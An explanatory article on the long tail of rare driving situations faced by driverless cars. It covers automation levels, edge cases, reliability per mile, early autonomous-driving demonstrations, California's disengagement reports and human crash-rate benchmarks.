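# The long tail of rare driving situations and the reliability required for driverless cars

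## What is a driverless car being asked to do, and what is the long tail?

A driverless car travels on public roads with software doing all of the driving and nobody ready to take over. Several companies now sell rides in such cars, which still mishandle some situations. Most of these situations are individually rare, but there are very many of them, and engineers call the whole collection the long tail. The long tail largely explains why a car can drive well for thousands of miles and still be unfit to drive alone.

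### Who does the driving

People use the word "self-driving" for two different jobs. In one, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and corrects its mistakes. In the other, the software has to handle every event itself, including its own breakdowns. The two look identical on an uneventful stretch of road, but the first is far easier for the software because a mistake corrected in time causes at most a moment's alarm.

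The usual scale for telling these jobs apart comes from the engineering society SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) separates the moment-to-moment work of driving (steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, signalling) from the fallback, which is what a person or the software does when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for. At Level 0 a person does everything. Level 1 automates steering or speed, and Level 2 automates both while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3 the software does all of the driving under defined conditions and the person may stop watching, but must take over when the car alerts them, typically with at least several seconds' warning. At Level 4 the software performs the fallback too. Level 5 removes the limit to defined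 conditions and covers every road situation a typically skilled human driver could manage.

So the human fallback disappears between Levels 3 and 4. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) states more plainly than the old one that human driving at Level 4 is "not needed to mitigate risk".

A car's automation level depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do, and no test can measure it. SAE International states that a prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it and corrects it. The level therefore doesn't show how often the car fails at the driving it is designed to do.

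Driverless operation means driving on public roads with no person, either in the car or watching it continuously from elsewhere, whose job is to take over. SAE International's definition is slightly looser because it concerns only the people on board. Developers first test with a safety driver, a trained person in the car who takes control when the software is about to fail. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, places this person in the driver's seat, supervising the car and its surroundings and able to take over immediately. California requires developers to move in order from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing to commercial service, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

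A disengagement happens when a test vehicle leaves automated mode, either because the software hands back control or because the safety driver steps in. California's earlier reporting rule, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, required companies to summarise their disengagements every year, with the location, a plain-language cause, and who initiated each one. The count is a poor measure of danger because a nervous safety driver raises it and an easy route lowers it. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV objects that companies over-reported routine deactivations with no bearing on safety, and it supports reporting safety-relevant takeovers instead.

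### Limits, stops and helpers

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Narrowing it makes the job easier, sometimes much easier. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, since physical barriers keep everything else off the route, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. A level therefore means little unless the ODD is also given. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Božović (2026) uses the robotaxis of Waymo, which Alphabet owns, as the standard example of Level 4, but the airport shuttles are also Level 4.

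In an ordinary car, the driver also keeps the car inside its ODD, for example by noticing that the weather has turned and slowing down or going home. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, count this among four duties that pass from the driver to the machine. The car must enforce its own limits, even in a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast. It must cope with an open world, meaning objects and events that nobody listed in advance. It must also fit in with everything else on the street. A human driver who sees a large fire some blocks ahead will often take another road, but a car that attends only to its own lane may end up in the fire crews' way. Finally, it must obey legal and ethical constraints even when they don't reduce crashes. A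 full stop at a stop sign would remain compulsory even if a study found that rolling through prevents a few rear-end collisions.

When the car cannot go on, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop. SAE International allows the car to stop in its lane, move out of traffic or return to the depot, depending on the fault and the road. Stopping lowers the car's own risk of a crash but can increase the risk to other people. Koopman and Widen observe, for example, that robotaxis in San Francisco obstructed emergency crews when they stopped for safety. They also consider stopping easier than detecting that the car has gone beyond its limits, which is especially hard when the relevant feature of the scene never appeared in the training data.

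In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers queries the car sends or suggests a path, while the car keeps driving itself. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time, and SAE International does not count this as driving automation.

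In August, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, issued guidance on training assistants for driverless cars, and AVSC (2026) describes their work as an important operational function for Level 4 and 5 vehicles. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, goes further and calls today's robotaxi services a hybrid of computer and human driver. His example is a car whose software cannot determine the colour of a traffic light. If the assistant gets it wrong, the software has no reasonable way to catch the error before the car accelerates into the junction. By SAE International's definition, the car did all the driving in this example. That is accurate but incomplete, and Koopman's description is more useful for understanding where the reliability comes from.

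### Ten thousand rare situations

Suppose that a car's world contains ten common situations and ten thousand rare ones. The common ones, such as a red light or a car braking ahead, come up all day. Each rare one comes up, on average, once in ten million miles. Somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait a thousand years for any particular one of them, so it is tempting to ignore the lot. But the chances add up:

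10,000 situations × 1/10,000,000 per mile = 1/1,000 per mile

Suppose there are ten thousand kinds of rare situation, and each occurs once every ten million miles on average. A driver who covers ten thousand miles a year would meet one of them about every thousand miles, or ten times a year. If there were only ten kinds, each just as rare, the same driver would meet one about once a century.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the long tail, the very large number of kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together come up often. A distribution with this property is called heavy-tailed. Driving more miles is a slow way to learn the tail. In this example, a test fleet that covers a million miles will have about a thousand rare encounters, nearly all of different kinds, and will still have seen fewer than a tenth of the kinds that exist. A twenty-mile demonstration has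 a 98 percent chance of encountering no rare situations.

Nobody has a complete list of the situations a car can meet on real roads. Some are more likely than others, and the world keeps changing. Koopman expects the hazards to be heavy-tailed. His paper with Widen treats this as a possibility that developers must not ignore, which is probably the safer claim.

Koopman also compares the problem to studying Powerball, an American lottery, by collecting the results of a million tickets. The sample would contain many small prizes but almost certainly no jackpot, even though people play for the jackpot. Similarly, severe crashes account for the harm that matters most, but they are so rare per mile that a large set of driving data may contain none relevant to the next one.

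### What counts as an edge case

Koopman defines an edge case as a situation that is missing or scarce in the data developers used to train the system, whether or not people find it unusual. The definition extends naturally to anything else they used to build or test the system. In everyday use, an edge case is something very strange. Most people would accept as an example the stop signs Koopman has seen at naval air stations, which hold road traffic for crossing jets.

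Ordinary things can be edge cases. Winter coats are an edge case for a system whose developers collected all their data in summer, and so are high-visibility vests if the test routes avoided roadworks. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or construction zones. An edge case can also fall between familiar conditions. Software that has learned from dry roads and wet roads may treat a damp road as either. A very rare situation, though, is not an edge case if the developers have prepared for it thoroughly.

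Combinations are harder to handle, because each part may be familiar. For example, a car may encounter a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed, and details like this combine in more ways than anyone could collect.

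Under this definition, safety depends on whether the car was prepared for a situation, not on whether the public finds it surprising. Supporters of a robotaxi company often excuse an embarrassing video by calling the incident a rare edge case, and critics reply that they see the same thing every week, but neither remark addresses whether the car was prepared. Koopman also says that any mistake by a driverless car, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case. That seems too strong. A system might mishandle something common in its training data, and calling every failure an edge case afterwards doesn't explain why any of them happened.

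Not every edge case ends badly, because software often copes with a scene that is new to it. An unsafe surprise is a kind of situation that the system handles dangerously and its developers have not yet found. Once they find it, it becomes a known fault that they can at least try to repair.

### Failures per mile, and the counting of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 99 percent is two nines, 99.9 percent is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. If a car has a probability *p* of failing in any mile, its reliability is −log₁₀ *p* nines per mile, and it drives an average of 1/*p* miles between failures.

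The unit of a reliability figure matters as much as the number. Suppose a car averages 30 miles an hour, makes ten driving decisions a second, and takes people on five-mile trips, and someone says it is 99.9 percent reliable.

| What succeeds 99.9 percent of the time | Failures | Average distance between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision | 36 an hour | 0.8 miles |
| Each mile | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
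| Each trip | 1 in 1,000 trips | 5,000 miles |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 6,000, so the percentage is useless on its own. "Failure" also has to be defined, because it might mean a poor decision that the software corrects a tenth of a second later, a disengagement, a dented bumper or a death. The share of distance a car drives itself doesn't show how often it needed a person. A car that drives itself for 95 miles out of 100 may have needed a person once, for five miles, or fifty times, for a tenth of a mile each.

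Analysts usually measure a driverless fleet by its events per mile and compare that with a human benchmark, the rate of crashes, injuries or deaths per mile among human drivers. Koopman compares the risk of dying in a car crash to a lottery. For each mile driven, it is about as likely as winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets at odds of one in 292 million each. That is roughly one death in 97 million miles, or very nearly eight nines of reliability per mile. The fleet's miles should be driven without a safety driver, who may prevent crashes the car would otherwise have had. Waymo publishes figures for rider-only miles, its term for miles with no human driver or safety driver in the car.

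If just one of the ten thousand rare situations in the invented world killed somebody every time it came up, and the car handled everything else perfectly, the car would kill once in ten million miles, roughly ten times as often as human drivers do. Hardly any situation is that deadly, so this calculation exaggerates the danger, but it helps separate three difficulties. The car has to handle situations that its developers have seldom or never seen. It has to fail rarely enough, across all situations combined, to be about as safe as human drivers. And its developers have to prove that it does before they remove the safety driver, even though the failures may be tens of millions of miles apart.

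## What did the early demonstrations show, and what did they leave out?

In 1995 an American and a German research team each let computers do most of the driving on very long motorway trips. Over the next fifteen years, cars attempted harder routes in a series of military contests and then in a Google project. The cars did what their makers claimed, but the drives mostly tested common situations, and the figures that made the drives famous were poor measures of how often a car still needed help.

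### Two long drives in 1995

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a modified Pontiac minivan, on a trip they promoted as "No Hands Across America". A program called RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler) used video images to find the road ahead and choose a steering direction. Navlab 5 only steered. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* mentions, in a parenthesis, that the researchers handled the throttle and the brake. They therefore controlled the speed and the gap to the car in front throughout the trip, including on the miles that counted as autonomous. The team measured success by the distance the van steered itself, which was 2,800 of 2,850 miles according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015). This is the source of the well-known 98 percent figure.

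In November 1995, Ernst Dickmanns and his group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich took VaMP, a converted Mercedes, from Munich to Odense in Denmark, mainly on motorways. Computers controlled both steering and speed, using only black-and-white cameras to see the road. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the group's own account, gives usual speeds of 80 to 130 km/h and a top speed of 180 km/h on an open stretch in northern Germany. The car very rarely strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre of its lane. It drove more than 1,600 km under computer control, including five uninterrupted stretches of over 100 km, the longest about 160 km.

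VaMP could not sense what was behind it, so its safety driver decided when it was safe to change lanes and triggered each of the 400 or more lane changes, which the car then carried out. At top speed the driver also watched for distant obstacles. Schmidhuber's *Best robot car so far*, a computer scientist's history of the field, says VaMP passed other cars automatically, but only the manoeuvre itself was automatic. In today's terms, VaMP was roughly equivalent to a Level 2 system and Navlab 5 to a Level 1 system.

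VaMP proved that cameras and the processors of 1995 could hold a car in its lane at motorway speed, in traffic, for an hour or more at a time. The group also used the trip to collect performance statistics and identify weaknesses. The next system would need a wider view of the area near the car, a stronger telephoto lens for distant obstacles, and colour vision, because construction sites had yellow lines beside the usual white ones. Above all, Dyna-Vision concludes, it would need to judge the quality of its own perception and decisions and detect its own errors. A driverless car must do this itself because it has no human supervisor to do it.

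In 2015, Pomerleau recalled that his team had expected fully autonomous driving in ten to twenty years. He considered that prediction not far off, and now thought commercial vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" away. The newer forecast was closer, since services with nobody at the wheel arrived about 25 years after his drive.

### Nobody in the vehicle

The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran three contests for vehicles with no one on board. The software had to steer, accelerate, brake and recover from problems without human help. People still set the course, supplied its coordinates shortly before the start, and followed in other vehicles with a radio control that could stop the driverless one in an emergency.

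The first two contests took place on closed desert courses in and around the Mojave. In 2004 no vehicle finished the 142-mile route, and the best one got a little over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The fastest was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg entered by a Stanford University team led by Sebastian Thrun. The team won a $2 million prize, according to CBS News' *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google*. For 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules while driving among each other and cars with human drivers. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's entry won. The town had four-way stops but no traffic lights or pedestrians.

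DARPA judged vehicles by whether they finished, how fast, and in 2007 how well they followed the rules. Teams could not report a percentage of autonomous driving, because a vehicle that got permanently stuck was eliminated. If the best entry of 2004 had carried a safety driver, a few minutes of help might have put it back on the track, and its team might have reported a single takeover. The contests therefore measured whether a vehicle could recover without a person, which the 1995 drives had not measured. By that standard, vehicles improved enormously between 2004 and 2005.

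The contests left out the public. On a closed course the organisers decide, within limits, what a vehicle can meet, and this design excluded most of the long tail. There were surprises, including collisions and long standoffs between robots, but there were no children, roadworks crews waving traffic through or fire engines.

### Google's thousand miles

Google began its self-driving project in early 2009 and drew on both winning teams. Templeton's *Google robocar breakthrough* (2010) describes a staff that included Thrun and Christopher Urmson, who had worked on Carnegie Mellon's entries. According to an article republished by the Rockefeller Foundation, the project's two initial goals were to drive 100,000 miles on public roads and to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ruled that on the ten routes nobody could intervene and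 the software could not disengage. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) dates the first completed route to December 2009 and the last to mid-2010.

The project's cars drove on much harder roads than the autobahn. They went down the steep hairpins of Lombard Street in San Francisco, across the Golden Gate Bridge, along the Pacific Coast Highway and around Lake Tahoe. The software controlled steering and speed using video cameras, radar and a laser range finder. It also relied on detailed maps. Space Daily, quoting Thrun's October 2010 announcement, reports that the team collected these maps in advance with manually driven cars. A safety driver always sat behind the wheel, and a technician monitored the navigation system.

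By that October, the fleet had driven 140,000 miles with occasional human intervention and 1,000 miles with none, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets*. Waymo's account describes the 1,000 miles as ten 100-mile routes completed over several months. That is a weaker result than the unbroken run suggested by Templeton's post, which describes stretches of up to 1,000 miles without a safety correction.

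Waymo does not say how many attempts each route took, so the thousand miles completed without help show that the car could do each route at least once, but not how often it failed. Suppose a car needs help once every 50 miles on average, at random. Its chance of finishing 100 miles without help is e⁻², about 14 percent, or roughly one attempt in seven. A patient team could complete all ten routes with such a car, and would probably need fewer attempts than that rate implies if it fixed whatever had spoiled the last one.

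X, the Google research laboratory that housed the project, writes that the team first had to show that a car could drive itself at all. The team did this on ordinary roads in ordinary traffic. Waymo now concludes that demonstration videos are fun but that the real challenge is to deliver millions of rides safely.

### Fifty miles by hand

The 98 percent of Navlab 5 leaves 50 miles in which a person steered, and those miles could have fallen in very different ways.

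| How the 50 manual miles might have fallen | Miles steered by the car per takeover | Takeovers in 10,000 miles of travel |
|---|---|---|
| One takeover of 50 miles | 2,800 | 3 or 4 |
| 50 takeovers of 1 mile | 56 | 175 |
| 500 takeovers of a tenth of a mile | 5.6 | 1,754 |

In the first case, a driver might have switched the system off once, for a long stretch of roadworks. In the last, the driver would have had to take over every few minutes. Publications from Dickmanns's group give more detail on VaMP, which drove an average of about 9 km between resets of the system. Over the 1,678 km that Schmidhuber's page gives as the autonomous distance, that makes nearly 190 resets, more than half of which the car carried out by itself. Five stretches of over 100 km made up about a third of the distance, so the rest of the trip averaged considerably less than 9 km between resets.

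The percentage of a trip driven automatically also depends on the trip's length. People drove about 80 km of VaMP's 1,758 km journey, so the car scored 95 percent. People took over for about the same distance in Navlab 5 (50 miles), but it scored 98 percent because its trip across the United States was longer. Unlike VaMP, Navlab 5 also relied on people to work the pedals. If Pomerleau and Jochem had covered another 2,850 miles of easy, empty highway with no takeovers, their score would have risen from 98 to 99 percent without any change to the software.

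A person takes over where the software is failing or looks about to fail, so the manual miles contain most of the problems that remain to be solved. In 2015 the car-parts supplier Delphi, whose predecessor Delco had sponsored Navlab 5, sent an automated Audi 3,400 miles across the United States. *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015) reported that the car steered itself 99 percent of the time and that drivers took control only in very tricky situations, such as a construction zone. Dickmanns had put construction sites on his list twenty years earlier. A mile through confusing cones counts the same towards the percentage as a mile of empty desert interstate, but a driverless car has to manage both.

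So the percentage describes how much of a particular route was easy for a particular car. The last one or two percent may require most of the engineering, so the figure is not the share of the problem already solved.

### California counts the takeovers

Counting disengagements was an improvement because it at least measured how often a person had to step in. California's first annual reports covered October 2014 to November 2015, and Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* lists the results. The last column here is calculated by division.

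| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 260 | 57 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,337 | 967 | 1.4 |
| Tesla | not stated | 0 | unknown |

Google's figure amounts to about three nines of reliability per mile. If each takeover had lasted a quarter of a mile, the fleet would have been 99.98 percent autonomous. Even at that percentage, takeovers could still become much rarer. According to Fleet Management Weekly, the next year's report listed 124 disengagements in more than 635,000 miles for Google's project, by then called Waymo. That is one in about 5,100 miles, about a quarter of the rate the year before.

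Delphi's row covers the same reporting period as its road trip, but only the trip made headlines. At one disengagement per 41 miles, a 3,400-mile drive would include about 83 of them. The real trip may have had far fewer, because it followed long highways and the California tests probably did not.

Miles per disengagement can mislead nearly as badly as the percentage did, because it depends heavily on the route. Urmson explained in an Atlantic Cities article, republished by the Rockefeller Foundation, that Google worked on freeways before city streets because they seemed simpler, with all the cars moving in one direction and making small adjustments. According to Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car*, city streets are far harder per mile than freeways, because the car has to keep track of hundreds of things that share a small space and follow different rules. A company that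 moves its test cars from freeways to city streets will therefore see its figure fall even as its software improves. A company that wants a better figure can move its tests back to freeways, or do its difficult testing outside the scope of the reports, which left out private roads, other states and simulation, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*.

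The companies also differed in what they counted. Fleet Management Weekly describes Waymo's 124 disengagements as "safety-related", but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine ones. A company that reported every routine handover would look far worse than a competitor that left them out, even if their cars were equally good. Hawkins, who covered the reports for The Verge, warned in 2019 that companies had so much leeway that the data could be misleading. The rule also exempted testing below Level 3. Because the manufacturer's intention determines the level, a company could in principle avoid reporting tests of ambitious software by declaring that the driver was supervising it.

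Cautious safety drivers also distort the count of takeovers. Templeton describes a driver in one of Google's early cars who took over as a precaution when a cyclist ran a red light, though the car might well have stopped by itself. A complacent driver would have waited, which would have made the figures look better.

Investors, journalists and rivals could all read the reports, so every precautionary takeover hurt a company's reputation. This gave managers an incentive to tell drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Nothing in the reports shows that any company did this, but a safety measure that improves when people take more risks is a bad one to publish as a score. The state said the reports were not designed for comparing companies, according to SCVNews.

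Companies also could not use counts of safety-driver takeovers to evaluate driverless cars, which have no safety driver, or to compare their cars with human drivers, for whom no equivalent figure exists.

### The reports end

By the end, few people defended California's disengagement reports. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, had already called them a reminder of how little there was to measure progress with. In February 2026 the California DMV (2026) published what appears to be the last annual set, covering more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. On 28 April, the state adopted new rules that dropped the reporting requirement. The department explained in its final statement that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

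Several narrower reports replace it. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists them by type of permit. A company testing with safety drivers must report collisions, miles driven, braking events and a new category called "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures". These are malfunctions or degradations that stop the system from reliably doing its part of the driving and lead the test driver to take over. A company testing without drivers instead reports immobilisations, in which a car gets stuck and needs manual intervention. Commercial driverless services also report immobilisations, but quarterly rather than monthly. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, so the new figures cover only a short period so far.

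The change removes much of the penalty for caution, because a safety driver can now take over on a hunch without adding to the count. But it may also let companies leave out some important takeovers. Suppose every sensor and computer is working normally, but the car misreads an unfamiliar scene and heads for the wrong gap without hesitating, and the driver grabs the wheel. The old rule plainly covered that takeover. Under the new one, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, although this is exactly how an unsafe surprise would look from the driver's seat. The takeover might appear in one of the other reports if the car had braked hard or hit something first, but perhaps in none of them if the driver reacted quickly.

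## How rarely must a driverless car fail?

Governments count human drivers' crashes, injuries and deaths, but nobody counts disengagements for them. Most people who ask how rarely a driverless car may fail want it to crash, injure and kill less often than human drivers do. How hard that is depends on which drivers, roads and crashes are counted.

### Miles between crashes, injuries and deaths

Much of this debate started with figures from *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They divided the country's deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes for 2013 by the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, publishes the same counts annually, most recently for the full year 2024 in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*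 (2026). The distances below, and the crash rate for 2024, come from dividing the published numbers.

| Event | Per 100 million miles, 2013 | Miles between events, 2013 | Per 100 million miles, 2024 | Miles between events, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 92 million | 1.19 | 84 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 1.30 million | 74 | 1.35 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 526,000 | 188 | 533,000 |

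Somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year would need about 9,200 years to cover 92 million miles, and about 53 years to cover 526,000.

The death rate has fallen since 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, also from NHTSA, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, or one death in 98 million miles.

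### Four orders of magnitude, at most

In the second year of California's disengagement reports, Waymo's test cars averaged about 5,100 miles per disengagement. In 2013, human drivers covered 18,000 times that distance per death. In nines of reliability per mile, the test cars had 3.7 and human drivers had almost 8.

The comparison is rough because it treats every takeover as if it had prevented a death, when most probably did not prevent even a crash. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyse a takeover afterwards to work out what the car would have done if the safety driver had not intervened. If this analysis shows that a fraction *f* of takeovers prevented a crash serious enough to report, the car would travel about 5,100/*f* miles between such crashes without its safety driver.

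| Disengagements that would have become reportable crashes | Miles between crashes | Compared with human drivers in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51,000 | 10 times as often |
| 1 in 100 | 510,000 | about as often |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1 million | a tenth as often |

About one in 170 police-reported crashes in 2024 was fatal. If the same share of the prototype's crashes had been fatal, the last column would apply to fatal crashes too, and the middle row would leave almost no gap. The same disengagement figure could therefore come from a car far worse or far better than human drivers, depending on *f*, which the public reports did not contain.

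The calculation also leaves out crashes that the safety driver failed to prevent. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's test fleet had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million automated miles between 2009 and 2015. Two caused injuries and none caused a death.

### Which drivers, and which roads?

Drunk drivers raise the average death rate on American roads. In 2024, according to NHTSA, 11,904 people died in crashes involving a driver or motorcyclist with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per decilitre, which was 30 percent of all road deaths. Without those deaths, the rate drops from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles. The rate for sober drivers is probably a bit higher than that, because this subtraction removes the drunk drivers' crashes but keeps their miles, and some of the crashes would have happened even if the drivers had been sober.

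Distraction played a part in 8.2 percent of deaths and drowsiness in 1.6 percent. Even if none of these overlapped with the alcohol deaths, removing all three groups would leave a rate of 0.71 deaths per 100 million miles, or one in 140 million miles. By these figures, an attentive, sober driver is less than twice as safe as the average, though the difference may be larger because police probably miss a good deal of distraction. NHTSA also found that 57 percent of the car and light-truck drivers in fatal crashes were neither drunk nor speeding and were wearing seat belts, though many of them may not have been at fault.

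The right benchmark depends on what the driverless car replaces. A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober driver should compare the robotaxi with sober drivers. A city that expects robotaxis to take drunk people home has good reason to include drunk drivers in the benchmark.

The death rate varies more with location than with sobriety. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 Massachusetts had 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles and Mississippi had 1.60. A driverless car that matched the national rate of 0.99 for those months would be about twice as deadly as human drivers in Massachusetts but much safer than those in Mississippi.

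| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, first quarter of 2026 | 1.60 | 62 million |
| United States, 2021 | 1.38 | 72 million |
| United States, 2024 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| The same, without motorcyclists' deaths | 1.00 | 100 million |
| The same, without alcohol-impaired-driving deaths | 0.83 | 120 million |
| Massachusetts, first quarter of 2026 | 0.49 | 204 million |

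Kalra and Paddock included motorcycles in their benchmark, although the death rate on them was about 20 times the overall rate. They reasoned that driverless cars might eventually replace all kinds of travel, and might make the roads safer for people who still ride motorcycles. That makes sense for a forecast about the whole country, but it makes the benchmark too lenient for judging a fleet of passenger cars today.

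City traffic is slower and more complex than traffic on rural highways, so it probably produces more minor crashes per mile but fewer deaths. If so, comparing a city-only robotaxi fleet with national rates would make it look safer than it is on deaths and less safe than it is on crashes. Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside motor vehicles also make up a larger share of road deaths in cities, at 31 percent in 2024 compared with 9 percent in rural areas.

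### Which crashes?

People often don't report minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite research suggesting that the real figures for 2013 were nearer 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, compared with the 6.18 million that police recorded. If a company counts every minor crash its cars are in, comparing its crash rate with police records will make its cars look more dangerous relative to human drivers than they are.

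Even the number of deaths depends on the counting rule. NHTSA includes people who die within 30 days of a crash, while NSC includes those who die within a year. This helps explain why the death rate in NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* is 1.12, while NHTSA's rate for the same months is 1.02.

The 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024 involved 10.9 million vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the matching human figure is how often a given vehicle is in a crash, which is once in 301,000 miles. The figure of once in 533,000 miles counts each crash only once, however many vehicles were in it.

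Google's early record shows how much these choices matter. Its cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, or one every 118,000 miles, which looks more than four times as bad as the human rate of reported crashes. Almost all of that difference came from comparing all of Google's crashes with only the reported human ones. Seven of Google's 11 were too minor to require a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Human-driven vehicles had a crash of any severity about every 141,000 miles in 2024, close to Google's rate. For reportable crashes alone, the rates were one every 325,000 miles for Google's cars and one every 301,000 for human-driven vehicles. Eleven crashes are far too few to say which was safer, and Google had safety drivers in its cars.

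### How safe is safe enough?

How far a driverless car must beat the chosen benchmark is a separate question. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued against demanding too large a margin. They modelled American road deaths over several decades under different assumptions about when driverless cars arrive, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars become safer.

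RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, cover 80 percent of American miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which don't arrive until 2040. People adopt these faster, in 30 years instead of 40, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

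The strict policy therefore leads to about half a million more deaths. In the early-release scenario, the cars become nearly perfect only five years before the strict policy's cars go on sale, so most of the extra deaths seem to come from the 20-year delay in adoption rather than from slower learning. According to the report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term.

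This is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but a weaker one for accepting a 10 percent improvement. The policy works as modelled only if someone can tell that a car is 10 percent safer than people, and RAND acknowledged that no accepted method existed for doing so. The death rate among human drivers can also change by more than 10 percent in a short time. It was 1.26 in 2023 and fell so much by 2025 that a car 10 percent safer than the average driver of 2023 would have been about 3 percent more dangerous than the average driver of 2025.

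The case for early release also depends on driverless cars becoming more common. If cars 10 percent safer than average had covered 1 percent of American miles in 2024, they would have saved about 39 lives. Nearly all the benefit comes decades later, when the cars are much better and far more common, so anything that interrupts their spread could lead to more deaths than early release prevents. People have little tolerance for mistakes by machines, and Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. She thought the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had earlier worked on Google's project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

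An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose driverless cars had replaced all human driving in 2024, cutting deaths among people inside vehicles by 30 percent but raising deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside them by 40 percent, with no change for motorcyclists. Total deaths would have fallen by 10 percent, enough to pass the lenient test. About 7,300 fewer vehicle occupants would have died, but so would about 3,400 more people outside vehicles, who, unlike the passengers, had not chosen to use the cars. A fairer standard would require that no large group of road users be worse off. That is harder to meet and much harder to check, because each group has fewer deaths to count.

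Driverless cars may also cause harm in ways that human drivers do not. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes caused by cyberattacks. Thousands of cars running the same software could make the same mistake on the same day because of an attack or a bad update, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. This risk would not show up in a fleet's past death rate.

These concerns support requiring driverless cars to beat the human benchmark by a clear margin instead of only 10 percent, checking safety separately for people outside the car, and starting with a small fleet. They don't justify waiting until 2040 in RAND's example. These requirements would give up some of the time RAND wants to save, but they would also lower the chance of the backlash Kalra feared.

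### The car must also keep moving

Developers can lower the crash rate by making their cars stop whenever the software's confidence is low, so a service that constantly blocks the road could still meet a standard that covers only safety. A driverless car must therefore also get stuck very rarely.

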